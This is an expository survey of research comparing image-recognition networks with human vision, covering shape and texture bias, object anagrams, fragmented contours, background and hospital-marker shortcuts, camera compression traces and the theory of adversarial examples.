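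The balance also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite images, and repeated the measurements with each. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections, including skin lesions and blood cells, while smoothing the texture greatly reduced it on the aerial and satellite images. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a network that used texture to classify them would be using the right cue.

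### The same pieces in another order

CLIP could match people closely on shuffled images without using shape as they do. People kept 97 per cent of their accuracy with nine shuffled tiles, presumably because one tile with an ear and an eye is enough to recognise a cat. A network that never used the arrangement of parts could keep its accuracy for the same reason. To test whether a network uses arrangement, an experimenter needs pictures in which the parts alone give the wrong answer or no answer.

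Baker and colleagues first scrambled silhouettes, which people failed to recognise and CNNs labelled as before. In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried a gentler change. They cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces, so that a bear's legs might point backwards under a forward-facing head. *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022), the study's data set, labels these figures "Frankenstein" and also includes whole and fragmented versions. The change made the animals harder to recognise for people but not for the networks. In York University's press release, *Study* (2022), Elder concludes that deep CNNs lack the configural shape perception of people and take potentially dangerous shortcuts. Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the method: flipping does not change a symmetrical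 shape, and black silhouettes hide small differences in arrangement.

In their own test, Doshi and colleagues use what they call object anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same sixteen square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a description. At every step, the model computed two corrections, one to make the current picture more like a wolf and one to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. They put the second correction back into the original order, added it to the first and applied the sum. After many steps, the pieces fit both descriptions.

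There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, and the configural shape score is the share of such pairs:

CSS = (number of pairs with both pictures right) / (number of pairs).

Random guessing among nine categories would label both pictures in a pair correctly 1/81 of the time, for a score of 1.2 per cent. A classifier that used only the contents of the pieces would give both pictures the same label, so it would never get a pair right. The score's main advantage over the shape bias is that making a model less sensitive to texture cannot raise it by itself.

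A network might still succeed without using the whole animal, by relying on the small new features that appear where two pieces meet. The BagNets test this because they can use features at the seams but nothing larger. They got between one and four of the 72 pairs right, so seam features up to 33 pixels wide are not enough.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. ResNet-50 had a configural shape score of 17 per cent, and the best models came near the human score. High accuracy on photographs did not guarantee a high score. A ViT trained on labelled images had a top-1 accuracy of 76.4 per cent on ImageNet but named both animals in only 17 of the 72 pairs, a score of 24 per cent. SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained on pictures paired with text, had an accuracy of 75.0 per cent and named both animals in 56 pairs, a score of 78 per cent. With only 72 pairs, each score has a standard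 error of about 5 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

Three kinds of training that raise the shape bias had little or no effect on the configural shape score: training on pictures with misleading textures, training the network to withstand small deliberate disturbances, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. Across all the models, the correlation between shape bias and configural shape score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. This is the most serious revision to the conclusions of the conflict experiment, because it shows that a network can learn to answer "cat" for the cat with elephant skin and remain nearly as bad as before at using the arrangement of parts.

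The low scores may partly reflect the style of the anagrams, which look like paintings in black on a grey background. A network trained only on photographs may fail on such images, while SigLIP learned from a much more varied collection. Two further experiments suggest that style is not the whole explanation.

In the first experiment, Doshi and colleagues limited which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, a ViT that learned from images without labels and scored 61 per cent. They applied the limit to one part of the network at a time. When each patch could receive information only from patches at most two steps away, the score fell sharply, particularly when the limit was in the middle layers. When they blocked the near patches instead, the score hardly changed. Allowing only near patches lowered the score less in the ViT that had scored 24 per cent. DINOv2's success therefore depends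 on combining information from distant parts of the picture, which is what the anagrams should require.

The second experiment compared the lists of numbers that networks compute for different pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar lists than two wolves made from different pieces, all the way through the last layer. In a high-scoring vision-language model, this was true only in the early layers. In later layers, the two wolves had the more similar lists, and sharing pieces no longer mattered.

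Models with higher configural shape scores also did better on noisy images, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. The score is therefore a useful predictor of performance on noisy images, although training on more images may improve both independently.

### Outlines broken into fragments

Unlike an anagram, which rearranges an object's parts, a drawing with most of its lines erased keeps the layout but little else. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) used such drawings in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* to study contour integration, the process by which people join separate fragments into a continuous outline.

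They started with photographs of objects from twelve everyday categories, extracted the contours and replaced them with small, separate marks. The densest version had as many marks as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12 per cent of that number. Half of the 50 participants saw short lines running along the contour, and the other half saw dots, which show the contour's position but not its direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.

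The researchers tested the models in two ways. For about 620 models, they translated the ordinary ImageNet labels into the twelve categories. For all 1,038 models, they also trained a new final layer on 120 fragmented pictures, ten per category, and left the rest of the network unchanged. This second test can detect category information in a network even if its usual labels do not fit such drawings.

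Nearly everyone recognised the complete contours. When shown only 35 per cent of the marks, people were still right about half the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The table uses the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results of people and existing models.

| Observer | 12% of the marks | 35% of the marks | All the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
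| Models with a new final layer | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Models with their usual labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Lonnqvist and colleagues describe most models as barely above chance, which fits the bottom row. Accuracy in the middle row is well above chance and matches people's at the sparsest level, but it rises much less than people's with each added mark. Many networks evidently hold some information about the broken outline that their normal answers do not reflect.

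Some models did much better than the averages. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to people's accuracy with no extra training. Among the 1,038 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of training images and only 0.33 with computation per picture. Network design mattered less than either. The largest training sets contained about five billion images, so the models seem to need far more pictures than a person sees before they can join fragments.

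The study compared lines with dots to check whether fragments were being joined. Both mark the same places, but lines also show which way the contour runs. People did much better with lines. Models also did better with lines, by a smaller margin that grew with the size of the training set. This is good evidence that the better models use the direction of the marks, but weaker evidence that they form a whole outline, because a line also gives more local information than a dot.

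Lonnqvist and colleagues then trained small ResNets on fragmented drawings as well as photographs. On the old conflict images, most of these networks had a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on misleading textures. Recognition of full-colour pictures got slightly worse. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration produces a shape bias. A simpler possible explanation is that the drawings contain no texture, so training on them would reward a network for using less of it.

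A network design may still be capable of the task even if it has produced poor results on fragments. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez showed that feed-forward networks can learn to connect separate line elements into a contour. The usual explanation of how people do this had relied on connections between neighbouring cells in the visual cortex, which these networks lack.

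### Silhouettes, surfaces and shading

Early CNNs had some success with silhouettes, naming about 40 per cent correctly in a test cited by Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*. The question is whether newer networks now recognise them as well as people do.

Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He of New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. Their study appeared in *iScience* on 17 September 2026, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to isolate different cues, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. Another set filled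 the frame with many small objects, which kept the details inside them but destroyed the usual overall outline.

The conflict experiment treated pictures of repeated objects as textures. Kato and He test surface patterns and repeated objects separately, so a network that recognises repeated objects but not surface patterns no longer counts as relying on texture.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Like the conflict experiment, this shows that people have an ability to recognise things by overall form that image classifiers lack or have to a lesser degree. With this many networks, one unusual design is unlikely to be responsible, but the results don't establish whether the cause is something the designs share or how the networks are trained.

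Silhouettes also remove shading, which is a cue to shape. For example, the light and dark areas on a mug show that it is round. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) suspected that networks had looked more texture-biased than they are because test pictures left shading out. They took 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones, and rendered each from twelve directions. Every view was rendered with each of 100 textures, once with shading and shadows and once as a flat filled outline. The background was black, so the texture appeared only on the object.

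The 125 participants named the shapes first and the textures later, with no limit on viewing time. The five networks only classified the pictures.

| | Flat outline | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks, answers matching the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, answers matching the texture | 27% | 19% |

All five networks gave more answers by shape than by texture on the shaded pictures, and four still did on the flat ones. Among answers that matched either cue, the standard ResNet-50 chose texture in 31 per cent on the shaded pictures and 44 per cent on the flat ones, compared with 78 per cent on the original conflict images. The preference for texture, the main result of 2018, thus disappears for the same kind of network when texture no longer fills the background and the objects are computer renderings from ten categories. Cutler and colleagues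 did not vary these conditions one by one, so their study cannot show which matters most.

The gap between networks and people remains very large. Only people were told which cue to report, but this can't explain the gap. Even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer, the networks would have reached only about 62 per cent on the flat pictures, well below the 87 per cent that people reached.

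Shading also helped people most with unusual views and networks most with familiar ones. People recognised objects from familiar angles equally well with and without shading, at 95 per cent. From unusual angles, such as an elephant from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. The networks gained 12 percentage points for familiar views and 8 for unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form when the outline is ambiguous, while networks use it as one more surface pattern that makes a picture resemble their training photographs. The comparison is limited because people already scored 95 per cent on unshaded pictures from familiar angles and had little room to improve.

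The researchers retrained a ViT to name the shapes in the shaded pictures, to find out whether the networks lacked information about shape or gave it too little weight. In one version they changed only the final layer, which sets how much each existing feature counts. Accuracy on shaded objects rose from 62 to about 98 per cent, and the network correctly named 83 per cent of the flat outlines, although it had trained only on shaded objects. Much of the information it needed was therefore present before the retraining. But the test used the same 100 objects as the training, so the network may have learned to recognise those particular objects, which is easier than recognising new ones by shape.

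## Backgrounds, hospital marks and camera traces

The experiments on shape and texture mostly change the object itself. But a photograph also shows the object's surroundings, which can go with a category as reliably as fur goes with cats. Researchers study such cues by changing the surroundings and counting the errors, or by auditing a trained system to find out which cues it uses.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

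Image models can rely on the background, such as grass, to recognize cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

Beery and colleagues measured the effect using camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures whenever something warm or moving passes. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They sorted 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest into 15 categories, such as "coyote" and "bird". They trained a CNN on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days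 and from nine other cameras in the region. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Picture | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar in both groups of places, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping shrinks the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the relative increase in errors, which Beery and colleagues stress, grows from 115 to 140 per cent. Neither figure measures the effect of the background alone, because a new camera also brings new lighting and angles, a cropped rectangle still contains some vegetation, and cropping makes the animal larger in the network's input.

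*WildIng* (2026) combines these photographs with pictures from the Serengeti to test how well models perform when the region changes.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into other scenes. They grouped the objects into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. One version of the test used backgrounds from other pictures in the object's own category, and another used backgrounds from a category chosen at random. Both versions have the same rough edges and other editing marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's category.

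The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s. One had learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other only the nine broad ones.

| Test picture | Trained on 1,000 categories | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

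The two networks do equally well on the original pictures, but a misleading background lowers the accuracy of one by 6 percentage points and the other by 14. Comparing the original pictures with the randomly mixed ones would have shown a drop of about 20 points for both, because it would have included the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting.

Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the network with 1,000 categories relied less on backgrounds. Finer categories might make a network rely more on the object, since most dogs appear in similar places whatever their breed. But when the researchers trained networks on 144 categories instead of nine, the loss in accuracy shrank by only 2.3 points. Using 16 times as many training pictures barely changed it.

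Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from cues other than the scenery. The filled-in area where the object had been can still reveal its size, and a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23 per cent on the backgrounds.

For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's category. They searched for the worst case, so this figure does not indicate how often a network fails in ordinary use. They also estimate that a standard network needed the background for 35 per cent of the pictures, meaning that it was right on the original and wrong after a random background swap. Cutting and pasting must have caused some of those errors.

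Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, yet their accuracy fell less when the background was misleading. They had evidently learned more about both objects and their surroundings.

### Naming an object that has been cut out

Only one of these experiments compared networks with people directly. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, made background pictures by blacking out the rectangles that mark objects in ImageNet, and object pictures by cropping to those rectangles. They trained a separate AlexNet on each kind. With 1,000 categories to choose from, the background network was right 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

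Few people know all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so Zhu and colleagues merged them into 127 for the comparison. Volunteers who knew these categories saw 256 pictures and spent about two minutes on each.

| Observer | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.3% | 18.4% |
| AlexNet, trained on that kind of picture | 75.3% | 41.7% |

People did better than the network with the object visible and much worse without it. But the network had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object blacked out, and the volunteers had no such practice. The result shows that backgrounds contain information that people don't extract, even with two minutes to think, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network does. When Zhu and colleagues gave the background pictures to an AlexNet trained on whole photographs, it scored 3.8 per cent on the 1,000 categories, about a quarter of the specialised network's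 score.

### Models trained on pictures from the web

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures. These collections contain far more cows on beaches than ImageNet does, so one might expect the dependence on backgrounds to disappear.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested how backgrounds affect CLIP models using CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They collected the photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on all the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those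 with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The model recognised 98 per cent of polar bears on snow and 71 per cent of those on grass.

The table shows how other models did. All are ViTs, from base size through large to the largest.

| Model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, base | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
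| CLIP, base | 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP, large | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, largest | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Classifier, base | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Training on five times as many pictures barely changed the drop, but careful filtering and larger models each reduced it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bigger web collection repeats the same associations, because most of the added pictures of polar bears also show them on snow.

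Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. This comparison is much weaker, since the photographs were chosen because a CLIP model did badly on some of them, and other CLIP models are likely to share its weaknesses. Older tests had started from the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers, which could favour CLIP in the same way, so Wang and colleagues deliberately started from a CLIP model's mistakes instead.

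The two groups may also differ in more than their backgrounds. Flamingos in the air, for example, have a different pose from flamingos in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, grouped similar patches of each picture, hid one group at a time from CLIP and measured how much the match with the chosen label weakened. If the patches that mattered most lay outside the animal, they attributed the error to the background. This applied to only 6 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7 per cent in the hard group. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, for example by labelling a jaguar as a cheetah. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found that for some CLIP models the gap between the two groups stayed about the same after they isolated the animal from its background.

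CounterAnimal therefore probably overstates the effect of backgrounds. But the method of Agarwal and colleagues may understate it, since it attributes each error either to the animal or to the background. Suppose CLIP gives two species of spotted cat nearly equal scores, and the vegetation makes the wrong one score higher. The method counts this error as a confusion between animals, because most of the evidence still comes from the cat.

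Agarwal and colleagues then built their own test, using an image-editing program to place objects from 33 categories in 20 scenes. CLIP's accuracy was on average 24 percentage points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Editing can also alter the object, so the average is an upper limit on the drop caused by the scene alone. Making the object smaller roughly doubled the background's share of the errors for most of the 18 models they tested.

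Larger models did not make fewer background errors on this test. Among models trained on the same two billion pictures, the background accounted for 16.9 per cent of the large model's errors and 17.8 per cent of the largest model's. Because the largest model made slightly fewer errors overall, both models made background errors on about 6.8 per cent of all the pictures. Larger models' smaller drops on CounterAnimal may partly reflect their skill with unusual poses and similar species. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated training data instead, but their figures support this only weakly. The background still accounted for 15.7 per cent of the errors made by a large model trained on a curated collection.

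*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) also found no special advantage in web-scale training. CLIP models fine-tuned on camera-trap photographs followed roughly the same trend as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so models with equal accuracy at familiar locations had about equal accuracy at new ones.

### How far the background is from the object

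In *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig graded how well backgrounds fit objects on a scale, rather than sorting them into fitting and unfitting. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used a program to fill the holes with plausible scenery, and pasted in objects from 918 categories.

The scale comes from trained classifiers. In its last layer, a classifier holds a list of weights u_i for every category i. Similar categories tend to have similar lists, so the distance between categories i and j is

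D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale. The distance of a pasted object from its background is its category's distance from the category that the background originally belonged to. By this measure, a hen is close to the scenery of another bird and far from that of a television.

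All 35 models tested, including CNNs, ViTs and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Their accuracy dropped by between 9 and 19 percentage points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest. It still fell after controls for the object's size and position and for visible seams.

The trend is an average over many scenes. In most natural scenes, recognition got worse as the mismatch grew, but in some scenes, more often those with human settings, it improved. The result also depends on how the mismatch is measured, since distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings gave differently shaped curves. Nobody has checked whether the classifiers' distances match people's sense of what belongs together.

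Bersch and colleagues also read off which category each patch indicated in the last layers of one ViT. In some failures, many patches indicated the right object but the network's overall answer was wrong, though the right category was nearly always among its top five. Most of the decline, however, occurred because the network more often failed to find the object in any large number of patches when the background was distant.

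Some recent vision-language models do considerably better than CLIP. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports results on Waterbirds, a test with birds pasted onto water or land. CLIP was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 31.5 per cent in the worst combination of bird and background. Qwen3-VL was right 86.5 per cent of the time overall and 70.6 per cent in the worst combination. Its accuracy still dropped even though it had instructions to ignore the background, so the dependence has become smaller but has not disappeared.

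The risk also varies by category. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost in each category on pictures without the category's usual spurious cues. The average correlation of these losses between pairs of models was 0.69, so models tend to have trouble with the same categories. Since the models differ in design and training, this suggests that the pictures are a common cause.

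### Which hospital took the X-ray

All these experiments began with a suspicion about backgrounds. In medicine, systems that had done well at one hospital did worse at another, which led researchers to cues they might not have thought to test.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained CNNs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

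To look for a reason, the researchers trained another network to tell which source an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that contribute most to an answer, showed that the corners, where technicians place metal markers, contributed strongly, but so did many other areas.

Knowing which hospital a picture came from makes pneumonia much easier to predict, because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia and only about 1 per cent of the others did. Ranking every Mount Sinai picture above every other one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. Most of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

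This does not prove that the network used this rule. Zech and colleagues tested the idea by selecting training pictures so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other. The network then scored higher on new pictures from the same sources, and lower on pictures from Indiana, than it did after training on balanced sources. That is good evidence that a network will use the hospital as a cue when it helps predict pneumonia, though the metal markers may be only a small part of how the network recognises a hospital.

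Many early Covid-19 datasets took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could give the right answer by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on such datasets in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks' AUC was close to 1 on new X-rays from the same sources but fell to roughly 0.7 on X-rays from elsewhere.

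They looked for the cues in three ways. Heat maps highlighted text markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders, as well as the lungs. They also trained a generative network to make X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of infected ones, and its changes included the markers and the borders. They then swapped markers between pictures by hand, which changed the diagnostic network's output. The swaps matter most, because a heat map can highlight a marker that has little effect on the output, and a generative network may change features that the diagnostic network does not use.

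### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the best-known example of an unsuspected cue. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. They examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs. The classifier was an older kind of program that summarises the statistics of small patches, and it recognised horses about as accurately as a deep network did.

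For each picture, researchers traced the score for "horse" back through the image classifier and divided it among the pixels, so that the shares added up to approximately the score. In many pictures, the largest shares fell on the horse or its rider. In others, they fell on a one-line copyright tag in a lower corner, from a website with many horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried the tag.

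Thousands of heat maps were too many to check by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program group maps with similar layouts, which put those with a bright corner together. When they removed the tag from the pictures in that group, the classifier no longer recognised the horses, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse". The ordinary test had not revealed the problem because its pictures came from the same collection and carried the tag just as often.

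Web-scale models need a similar but larger search. *From What to How* (2025) automatically flagged internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident answers. People then inspected what these components responded to and found more than 220 cases of failure, including some that involved written words in the picture, spurious visual cues or names with two meanings, such as "crane". Larger versions of CLIP were better at telling true members of a category from pictures that contained only a misleading cue.

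### Which dataset a picture came from

Liu and He (2024) showed in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* that networks can use differences between images that people hardly notice. They trained a network to identify which of three large web collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, a picture came from. Although all three collections were meant to be varied, the network was right on 84.7 per cent of new pictures, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

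Memorising its training pictures would not have helped the network with new ones. As a check, Liu and He also divided a single collection into three parts at random and trained networks to tell the parts apart. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing.

Liu and He gave the same task to 20 people with experience in machine learning, who averaged about 45 per cent. This shows that the collections differ in ways that networks learn easily and people do not, but it does not identify those differences. Networks stayed accurate when the pictures were blurred or had noise added, so very fine detail cannot be the only cue. The collections may also differ in content, such as their subjects and composition. Success at this task also does not prove that a network uses the collection's identity to recognise cats.

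### Which camera took the picture

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the slight traces, normally invisible to people, that cameras and the software that stores their pictures leave in the pixels. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail to save space. These traces depend on the camera's make, its settings and the quality setting used to save the file.

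The researchers tested vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict, from those numbers alone, which camera took the picture or how it was compressed. The classifier did much better than chance, so the numbers contain this information.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether the traces affect recognition. They classified each test picture by finding the stored examples with the most similar numbers. In one condition, the examples of the right category had the same compression as the test picture and all the others had a different one. In the other condition, they reversed this. Compression is unrelated to what a picture shows, so accuracy should have been the same in both conditions, but it differed. The size of the difference measures how much the traces interfere.

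They suspected that encoders learn the traces because some categories go with certain cameras and settings. Photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, for instance. To measure the association between category and compression, they used Cramér's V,

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))),

where χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the two were unrelated, n is the number of pictures, and k is the number of categories or the number of compression settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It was only 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but they had also seen more pictures and categories.

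Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the association themselves. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category, saved a chosen percentage of its pictures with that setting and the rest with random ones, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When all the settings were random, the compression of a picture could hardly be identified from the numbers the network computed for it. As the percentage rose, compression became easier to identify and interfered more with recognition. Resizing and the make of the camera also became easier to identify, although they had not tied either to the categories. The network had apparently learned to pick up fine traces in general.

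The researchers also trained CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures from the web collection LAION, in which the association between subject and camera settings was strong, natural or weak. Stronger associations again led to more interference, though they did not consistently make the settings easier to predict.

A network can also detect a trace and then largely discard it. In the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about compression increased through the third of five blocks of layers, then decreased. In the network trained with strong associations, it kept increasing. The effect on ordinary recognition therefore seems mild, but it becomes serious when the association is strong.

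### How people use context

People rely on context too, sometimes with good reason. Biologists who label camera-trap pictures often cannot identify an animal in a dark or blurred frame. According to Beery and colleagues, they look for a clearer frame in the same sequence and follow the animal's movement between the two. Xiao and colleagues note that a person may also need the background when the object is blurred or distorted.

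A simple model shows why using context need not lead to mistakes. Suppose the animal's appearance is O times as likely if it is a cow as if it is not, and the background alone gives odds of B to 1 in favour of a cow. If appearance and background vary independently within each category, the combined odds are O × B to 1. In the invented collection of cow pictures from the first section, B is 950/50 = 19 on grass and 1/19 elsewhere. When a cow stands on a beach, an observer who sees it clearly, with O = 1,000, has odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of a cow. An observer who gets only O = 10 from the animal has odds of about 2 to 1 against.

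Both observers use the background correctly for pictures like those they learned from, but only one misses the cow. The experiments suggest that people resemble the first observer more than networks do. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people were more accurate than AlexNet when judging from the object and far less accurate when judging from the background. However, their advantage on objects was only 6 percentage points, and AlexNet is an old network.

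When an object is in plain view, its surroundings change a person's answer less often than a network's. Networks also use a wider range of accompanying cues, including compression traces and differences between image collections, which people barely perceive. The evidence for this second difference is more direct, because Liu and He gave people and networks the same task. Xiao and colleagues inferred the first difference from the fact that people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. They did not test people on the swapped backgrounds, so the human equivalent of the network's loss of 6 or 14 points is unknown.

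### What audits and experiments can each establish

An experiment can only test a cue that someone has thought of, and nobody would have designed a study of copyright tags on horse pictures before heat maps revealed them. An audit also examines the system people intend to use on the pictures it will process, so it can measure how often a cue occurs in them, which experiments with pasted objects or artificial compression settings cannot do.

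An audit alone rarely establishes that a cue changes a model's answer. A heat map shows where the evidence lies in an image, but not what it consists of. A bright patch over a shoulder on an X-ray could reflect the patient's posture, the exposure or the bone. If a simple classifier can identify the camera from an encoder's output, the output contains that information, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Only changing the cue while keeping the rest of the picture the same can show whether the cue affects the answer and by how much.

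*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested a background cue that an audit had flagged for the loggerhead, a sea turtle. The researchers added random noise to that part of the pictures and left the rest, including the turtle, unchanged. ResNet-50's accuracy on these loggerheads fell from 97 to 23 per cent, and CLIP's fell from 85 to 31 per cent. However, noise is unfamiliar to a network and may disturb it in ways that a different stretch of sea or sand would not, so swapping real backgrounds would give a better estimate of how much the cue matters.

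## Images built from the models themselves

The earlier experiments tested cues that someone had thought of or that an audit had found in existing pictures. A researcher with access to a trained network can also compute an image that shows what the network responds to. Unlike training, this procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels a little at a time until the network responds in a chosen way.

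### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is a picture altered to make a network misclassify it, usually so slightly that people notice nothing or only faint noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe a network that recognises an elephant but confidently labels the same picture "clock" after such a change. To make an adversarial example, a researcher chooses a wrong category t and searches for the picture x′ with the lowest penalty L(x′, t), without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε may be as small as 2.

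Pictures that fool one network often fool others with a different design or different training photographs, so quirks in one network's weights cannot fully explain the errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace the errors to patterns in the training photographs.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. For two categories, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let E stand for the average over images. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

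E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above 0,

E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf_δ picks the worst result that any permitted change δ to the image can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, because small changes can destroy or reverse its connection with the label.

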